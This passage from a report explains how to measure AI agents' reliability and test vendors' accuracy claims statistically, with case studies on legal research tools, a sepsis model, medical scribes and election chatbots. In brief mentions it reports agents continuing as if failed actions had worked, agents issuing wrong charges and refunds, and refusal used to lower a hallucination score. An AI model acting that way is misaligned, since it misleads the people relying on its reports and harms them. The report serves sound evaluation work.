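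The combined safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that wiped a database once in every 100 tasks would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins. That is better for a buyer because an average of reliability measures can hide a bad result as easily as an average of benchmarks can.

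### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys.

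Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy and almost always improved predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. It did not reliably improve consistency, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same correct answer every time will fail every time if the key is wrong.

Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of the data, and simulated faults such as timeouts in 20% of tool calls. The fault test was milder than that figure suggests, because only about 2% of calls would fail permanently. In the paper's outline of the code, the software retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%.

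Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On GAIA, they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but rewording still made some perform worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

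Every agent had low outcome consistency, with scores from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard. With five runs per task, even a score of 0.87 means the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for roughly 14% to 20% of tasks. Failing a task every time also counts as consistent. The least accurate agent, which was right only 16.7% of the time, scored 0.80, while one with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.71. Buyers should therefore read this measure alongside accuracy or use pass^k, which gives no credit for repeated failure.

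These scores are higher than those in an early draft of the paper, which mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results. The dashboard explains the correction. In late November 2026, the dashboard's newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the GPT-6 generation. Li and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra are encouraging on consistency, but they come from different tasks and don't establish a trend.

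### Whether accuracy will make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow, since it comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. They relied on a language model to judge safety, and other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. They also set the agents' randomness to zero, which may have made them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Consistency isn't always desirable either, since a brainstorming tool should vary its ideas.

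Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't estimate that probability, because nobody has settled what conditions an agent will meet or what should count as a failure. A buyer therefore can't convert an overall score of 0.85 into an expected number of failures per month.

In response to a more basic objection, Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make separate reliability measures redundant only if they were always right, since such a system is also perfectly consistent and can safely state 100% confidence. They say agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. Until agents get there, two systems with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. In *New Paper*, a commentary on the early draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unattended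 work with high stakes would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue. If errors are random, a system that is 99% accurate has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 repetitions without a mistake, while at 99.9% the chance is about 90%.

The objection already holds for some narrow jobs. In Roig's office tests, some models passed a task 240 times out of 240, so a separate consistency score would add little. The objection doesn't yet hold for Li and colleagues' business tasks, where even Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts for fewer than half of the tasks.

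Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has barely improved, but they designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. Buyers of newer models should still see considerably fewer failures on tasks like these than they did two years ago, even if the remaining failures are almost as hard to predict.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that uses tools has more chances to go wrong than a program that gives a single answer. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and all of them have to succeed, the chance of finishing correctly is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. At 95% per step, it is about 36% for 20 steps, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy on individual steps for a product that fails most 20-step jobs.

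This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If errors are not independent, the success rate for 20 steps at 99% each could range from 80%, if no two errors fall in the same job, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of jobs. Corrections can matter even more. If an agent gets 95% of steps right at first and repairs 80% of its errors, its effective rate is 99% per step, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

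An agent is more likely to repair an error that it can detect. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of a computer command with an invented option. If the command stops with an error message, the agent can try again. But the command may instead run and do something slightly different from what the agent intended, and later steps will then build on the mistake.

The number of steps in a task can be a poor predictor of success. In Li and colleagues' results, retail tasks took 4.4 actions on average and insurance tasks took 4.7, but the average success rate across 14 models was 59% on retail and 33% on insurance. Hotel and travel bookings took 8.8 actions, yet the models did better on them (40%) than on insurance.

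On average, 80% of failed runs went wrong mainly because the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 97%. Some agents carried on as if the failed action had worked. Agents did much better in Rabanser and colleagues' fault test, perhaps partly because a retry can fix a timeout but not a request that breaks a company rule.

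The success rate per step may also change during a long job, as errors build up in the agent's notes and files. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists this as an open research problem, because current tests mostly cover individual tasks. A buyer therefore can't use an agent's accuracy on each step to calculate how often it will finish a job, and needs results from repeated runs of the whole job.

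## How many test cases a stated error rate needs

If a product gets 98 of 100 test cases right, its vendor can honestly report a score of 98%, but another 100 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The buyer cares about the true rate, which is the share the product would get right over an unlimited supply of such cases. The number of cases tested mostly determines how far the score could be from that rate.

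### The range around a test score

The usual starting point is the binomial model, which treats every case as an independent draw with the same chance of an error, *p*. The chance of exactly *k* errors in *n* cases is then

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* cases from *n*. A product with a true accuracy of 98% will score exactly 98 out of 100 in only 27% of tests. It will get a perfect score in 13% of them, and 95 or lower in about 5%.

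To build a confidence interval, a tester runs this calculation backwards, from the score to the true rates that could plausibly have produced it. A product with a true rate of 93% would score 98 or more out of 100 in only about 2.5% of tests, and one with a true rate of 99.76% would score 98 or less about as rarely. The 95% interval for a score of 98 out of 100 therefore runs from about 93% to 99.8%. A score of 980 out of 1,000 narrows it to between 96.9% and 98.8%. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases make it only three to four times narrower.

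Many testers use a shorter formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / *n*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI developers to report such error bars when most question-and-answer benchmarks had none. The formula works well for thousands of questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that it understates the uncertainty for a few hundred or fewer. In their simulations, its "95%" intervals for 100-question tests contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. After a perfect score, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though a product that is really 98% accurate has a 13% chance of a perfect score on 100 cases. Bowyer and her colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software includes, and consider the exact method used above (the Clopper–Pearson interval) too cautious.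 For a claim to buyers, though, a little too much caution seems better than too little.

It also matters which kind of accuracy an interval estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. A buyer needs the second, because the buyer will use the software on cases that weren't in the vendor's test. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test. Among the 22 models in the report, some pairs differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

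The report also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It often gives narrower intervals from the same data but requires more assumptions. It can also separate variation among repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies, but on the table questions their answers to the same question were more consistent and their scores varied more between questions. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited procurement specialists and others to comment on a separate draft guide. The guidance is voluntary, so a vendor can still publish a bare percentage.

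### What a test with no errors proves

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. No errors in 100 cases means the true error rate is probably below 3%, and no errors in 1,000 means it is probably below 0.3%.

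Solving for *n* instead gives the number of error-free cases that a claim needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for tests that try to provoke harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same for any error. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 error-free cases, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. Kaur concludes that a few hundred cases are good evidence about failures that happen 1% of the time, but almost worthless for much rarer ones.

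Testing 299 cases is a modest demand for many products, but it can be expensive where only experts can supply the right answers. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 each. At that price, 299 contracts would cost nearly $1.2 million.

Pieces Technologies claimed a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 for its AI summaries of patient records. Showing this takes 299,572 error-free cases. At five minutes each, a clinician would need about 25,000 hours to check them. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number of cases at three billion. It proposes instead proving mathematically that a program is correct on most inputs and testing only the rest. If the proof covered 99% of cases, about 30 million tests on the remaining 1% would be enough. Such proofs are feasible for some conventional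 software, but nobody has one for a language model summarising medical notes.

A single error raises the requirement considerably:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 0.62% |
| 250 | about 28,000 | 0.90% |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same bounds to software that controls simulated robots, also finds that the number of tests grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. A vendor should therefore plan enough cases to allow for some errors. A product with a true error rate of 0.5% satisfies a claim of "below 1%", yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for a true rate of about half the limit and controls both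 the risk of failing a good system and the risk of passing a bad one. With 1,941 cases and up to 12 errors allowed, the 0.5% product would pass about 82% of the time.

The tester has to choose the number of cases in advance. *CORE-RL* suggests adding cases only while a pass still looks possible, which saves money but needs a correction for the extra chances to pass. Suppose a tester stops at 299 cases if there are no errors, continues to 473 if there are any, and continues to 628 if there are still too many. Without the correction, a product with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

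Which cases count depends on the claim. A vendor who says that a skin-cancer tool misses fewer than 1% of cancers needs to test it on 299 cancers with none missed, and harmless marks do not count towards the 299. If 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, as in the NHS, the vendor would need to test about 5,000 patients.

Vendors usually need even more test cases to show that their system is better than a competitor's. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 cases per system to reliably distinguish a 0.5% error rate from a 1% error rate. Larger differences between less accurate systems are easier to detect. In Miller's example, about 1,000 questions were enough to detect a gap of three percentage points.

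### When 300 cases are worth fewer

All of these numbers require independent cases, but test cases often come in clusters. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, so software that misreads one will probably misread others. The standard correction divides the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the average number of cases in a cluster and *ρ* is how strongly results within a cluster are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

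If 300 invoices come from 12 suppliers, 25 from each, and *ρ* is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the test gives as much information as about 88 independent cases. If the software made no errors, the test would then show that its error rate is below about 3.4%, not 1%. If the software always got either all or none of a supplier's invoices right, the test would give only as much information as 12 cases, and the upper bound would be 22%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate and prefers models that include the clustering directly. A test with no errors also can't be used to estimate *ρ*, so the tester has to take a cautious value from earlier data.

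Miller found that on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, accounting for this clustering tripled the margin of error. A sample of independent questions one-ninth the size would have been about as precise.

Running the same case repeatedly creates the most extreme clusters. Repeated runs are essential for measuring consistency, but running 30 cases ten times each is not equivalent to testing 300 different cases. If a product always fails the same 1% of cases, there is a 74% chance that none of them are among the 30, and repeating those 30 would not reveal the failures. Repetition does make each case's result less noisy, but in one of Miller's examples, even unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds of the variance in the average score.

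Kaur found this confusion in the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one harmful answer. That supports an estimate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts would do so. It does not give the rate for individual answers, which are what users receive, because the card does not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

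A large test cannot make up for leaving out kinds of cases that the buyer has. Suppose a vendor tests invoice software on 10,000 typed invoices and finds no errors, but a tenth of the buyer's invoices are handwritten and the software misreads half of those. The buyer will see an error rate of 5%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate for typed invoices, but no bound for handwritten ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends measuring each kind of document separately and weighting the results by its share of the buyer's work. Lonkar also advises that if a supplier's invoices will appear in the test, all of that supplier's invoices should be kept out of development, because software may do much better on layouts used to develop it.

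Reporting results separately for each subgroup is also difficult because subgroups are often tiny. If a study of 1,000 patients includes ten people with black skin and the software makes no mistakes on them, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 26%. To show a rate below 1% in each of ten groups, a vendor would need 299 error-free cases from each group. A tester can include extra cases from rare groups, as long as the overall average weights each group by its normal share of cases.

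A vendor that runs many tests can also get a good result by chance. Suppose it tests software on 20 kinds of document, with 299 cases of each, and the true error rate is exactly 1% on all of them. Each kind has a 5% chance of showing no errors, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to beat 1%. An advertisement that mentioned only that result would be misleading. The vendor could avoid this by naming the kind of document it will report before testing, or by dividing the 5% risk among all 20 kinds, which raises the requirement from 299 error-free cases to 597 for each kind.

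### Mistakes in the grading

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. When a claimed error rate is very low, even a careful grader may make more mistakes than the product. If human graders wrongly reject one correct answer in 200, a perfect product has only a 22% chance of passing a 299-case test that allows no errors. Overlooked errors are more dangerous for the buyer. If graders miss a tenth of the product's mistakes, the test needs 332 cases with no errors found, instead of 299. Lonkar recommends that two people label each critical item independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements and a separate label for ambiguous items.

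Developers increasingly use a language model as a judge because it can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Suppose a contract-reading tool is right 99% of the time and an AI judge grades 10,000 of its answers. The judge accepts 97% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of wrong ones (its specificity).

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,603 | 297 | 9,900 |
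| Wrong answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 9,613 | 387 | 10,000 |

The judge reports an error rate of 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and more than three-quarters of the errors it reports are right answers that it marked wrong. A more lenient judge could make the product look more reliable than it is. If it accepted every right answer but caught only half of the wrong ones, it would report an error rate of 0.5%.

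Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the score with a sample that people have also graded. The people's answers give estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and then

true accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.9613 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.99, the tool's true accuracy. But the precision of the correction depends on the hand-checked sample. If the 97% came from 200 right answers, the corrected accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, far too wide to support a claim of 99%. If people had instead graded 200 of the tool's answers and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 1.4 points.

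Lee and colleagues find that a corrected AI judge has the greatest advantage over human grading when true accuracy is near 50%, so it offers less of an advantage for testing a vendor's claim of 99%. In a test on human preferences between chatbot answers, none of seven judges gave more precise results than the same number of human grades used alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

For very accurate products, an AI judge may be more useful as a filter. People could check all 387 rejected answers in the example and find the 90 real errors among them. They would also need to check a random sample of the accepted answers. If they found no errors in a sample of 1,000, they could conclude that probably fewer than 0.3% of the accepted answers were wrong.

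A vendor also can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one model's answers will carry over to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge grade two models on biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. It was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Since the correction divides by this number, a one-point error in the score becomes an 11-point error at 0.09. In one comparison, reusing one model's hand-checked sample for the other made the better model appear worse with high confidence. Vendors should therefore hand-check a fresh sample when they change the model inside a product. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a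 group of nine countries and the European Union, also calls for checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Stating the claim as a lower bound

A vendor can allow for chance by advertising the lowest accuracy the test supports instead of the score itself. The usual 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk that the true accuracy is below the interval and a 2.5% risk that it is above. A buyer loses nothing if the product is better than advertised, so a lower bound can use the whole 5% for the risk that the true accuracy is below it.

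| Test result | Score | Claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 98% | at least 93.8% |
| 980 of 1,000 | 98% | at least 97.1% |
| 9,800 of 10,000 | 98% | at least 97.8% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | at least 97.0% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | at least 99.7% |

A perfect score on 100 cases supports a slightly weaker claim about reliability than 20 errors in 1,000 cases. If vendors reported only point estimates, the one that tested less could advertise the higher accuracy.

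Lonkar uses the same kind of bound to decide whether software may process financial documents without human review. The software has to meet a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as wrong amounts or a payment read as a receipt. Similarly, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators certify a system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within a set limit. Statistics cannot supply that limit, because it depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

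A vendor of invoice software might say: "Version 3 read the total correctly on 980 of 1,000 invoices, drawn at random from 1,000 suppliers new to the software. With 95% confidence, it is right on at least 97.1% of such invoices." An advertisement could shorten this to "at least 97% accurate on invoice totals" and link to the rest. The vendor could raise the advertised figure by improving the product or testing it on more cases.

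## What independent tests of advertised AI products have found

Vendors rarely state their claims precisely, so independent testers usually have to decide what a claim means before measuring anything, and that choice can change the result a great deal.

### Legal research tools and hallucinations

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing false information that sounds plausible. In 2023 and 2024, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States told lawyers that their new AI tools had largely solved this problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind Westlaw's tool, "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". This method searches a legal database for relevant documents and gives them to a language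 model along with the user's question.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to the tools. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned the law of a particular place or time, 30 were about simple facts and 22 contained a mistaken premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if any of it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no citation for its main points.

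| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited Thomson Reuters product, matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because most of its answers were incomplete. A vendor could lower its product's rate in the same way, by making it refuse more questions. Westlaw's rate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 40%, well above zero. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so using one helped.

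The error rate on a typical lawyer's questions is probably not 33%, because the researchers designed the test to find errors that retrieval doesn't prevent. The tools were most accurate on questions with a mistaken premise, so trick questions don't explain the result. Answer length explains some of it, because a longer answer contains more statements that could be false. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219.

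Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real opinion by another judge. The link led to a real document, so LexisNexis could call the citation hallucination-free, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would still be wrong. When LexisNexis released a new version after the test, it said "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free".

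Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. Critics said this meant the study was comparing different kinds of products, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*. The company then gave the researchers access, and the main tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

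In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. Half of the score was for accuracy, which required a correct answer with no incorrect elements. Alexi announced on Business Wire that it had scored 80% for accuracy, against 71% for the lawyers. Without the lawyers' score, a buyer who saw the 20% shortfall might assume that a lawyer would have done better. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the lawyers still won in about a third of the question categories.

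The test is less useful for choosing between products. All four finished within four points of each other, according to LawSites, and a score of 80% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The market leaders were also missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. At least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be higher than those of the market as a whole.

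Some evidence on the leaders' newer tools comes from the courts. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October case in which someone admitted to taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court cases with hallucinated material, 1,264 of them from 2026. These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that most of the reported incidents seem to involve consumer chatbots rather than specialist legal products.

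Some newer advertising would be harder to test. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* describes CoCounsel as "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which has no agreed meaning for a test to disprove. By contrast, a tester could check Westlaw's promise of "comprehensive reports" on the laws of all 50 states by looking for missing statutes.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure of such a model is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

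Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Outside tests of this version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so the model matched Epic's figures at some hospitals but fell far short of them at others.

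The first version had at least two design problems that could have caused this. It used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Epic had also checked the model's predictions against labels not based on clinical criteria. In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed these problems and let each hospital tune the model on data from its own past patients.

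Epic told researchers in a video meeting that the new version of its sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) checked this claim in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

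| | AUROC | Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | Alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The results supported Epic's claim. Performance was just below the advertised range at Michigan and well above it at Emory and MetroHealth. The old model, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so easier patients alone don't explain the improvement.

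Part of the reason may be that the developer and the testers now used the same definition of sepsis. Epic trained the new version on an international clinical definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and Wong and colleagues judged it by that definition too. Their test may also have slightly overstated the model's performance, because doctors who saw an alert may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the definition. However, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models.

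A product that meets this claim could still disappoint a buyer. Only 3.3% of the visits involved sepsis, so even a model that ranks patients well raises mostly false alarms. The AUROC also depends on what the tester counts as a case. The AUROCs in the table are based on one case per hospital visit, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged every score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, as in the table's last column, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.85.

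The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises that early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

### Errors in AI-written medical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note. Even studies that report low hallucination rates, around 1% to 3%, differ in what they count as a hallucination. *Beyond human ears* explains that some count only factual inaccuracies, while others also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies.

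The unit in which errors are counted matters just as much. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that uses video as well as sound on simulated medication histories. The scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 data points incorrectly, or about 2%. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth, and another was a prawn allergy recorded as no allergies. If each note contained 20 such data points and the errors were independent, only about 65% of notes would be free of errors.

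A count of errors per note is not enough either, because some errors, such as a missing allergy, matter much more than a clumsy sentence. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes over two months in 2024. They checked 356 of the notes for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

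A sample of 356 notes is still far too small to test a claim about very rare errors, such as Pieces Technologies' claimed rate of 1 in 100,000. Even if none of the notes had contained a severe error, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.8%.

It is also hard to find someone to grade the notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians checked their own. They knew what had happened in the room, but someone who overlooks an omission when signing a note may overlook it again in an audit. Vendors sometimes report how much of each note the doctor edited, but this measure also misses errors the doctor overlooked, and it counts changes of style. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions in all of them.

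### Chatbots on voting rules

Before the November 2026 US midterms, AI companies promoted their chatbots as a source of voting information without giving an accuracy figure. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), for example, says the company is helping people "access reliable voting information". A voter could reasonably take this to mean that ChatGPT gets registration deadlines right.

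Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI products. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote contained a wrong or outdated claim. Only 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

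Error rates again varied widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Gardner's announcement doesn't give the number of October answers, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for these rates. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

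McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had put some of their questions through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that its internal comparison had found Claude's answers from the developer interface and the website comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

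Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a model without the website's instructions and tools differs from the system voters use. But the nonprofit's comparison addresses it, and Anthropic's statement that safeguards "may" have been inactive doesn't show that they would have corrected the deadlines. Publishing the paired answers would let others judge. The developer-interface results would still interest a company planning to build its own voting guide on Claude.

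Testing the consumer product avoids this dispute but is slower. For States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers used a free ChatGPT subscription and tested Google's AI both in a private browser session and through an account with a history of election-sceptical browsing. They collected 402 responses in the main round.

### Why the figures differ and what they say about the market

A chatbot's measured failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which four chatbots' election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", but only about 36% of the answers contained a factual error. A company and a critic could accurately cite very different figures from that test.

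The same product can also perform differently on different cases. Alerts from Epic's new model were correct twice as often in Oregon as in Michigan. Workado's detector of AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate, was 53% accurate on general content.

Vendors often reply that a test covered an old version. This is a fair answer for someone choosing a new product, but not all customers upgrade. In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

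These tests can't establish how common overstated claims are. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation covers particular tools and tasks. Even a random sample of this size would leave the rate of overstatement very uncertain. If outsiders checked ten randomly chosen claims and found seven overstated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of overstated claims across the market would run from 35% to 93%.

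The products that outsiders have tested are also far from a random sample. Researchers probably prefer to test well-known products and claims that sound too good to be true, which would make overstated claims look more common than they are. Vendors that refuse access or withhold poor results have the opposite effect.

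## What evidence US advertising law requires for an accuracy claim

In the United States, a company must have evidence for an accuracy claim before the advertisement runs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can therefore challenge a claim by asking the seller for its evidence, without first testing the product. This is important for AI because outsiders test only a small share of AI products. The FTC's power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce.

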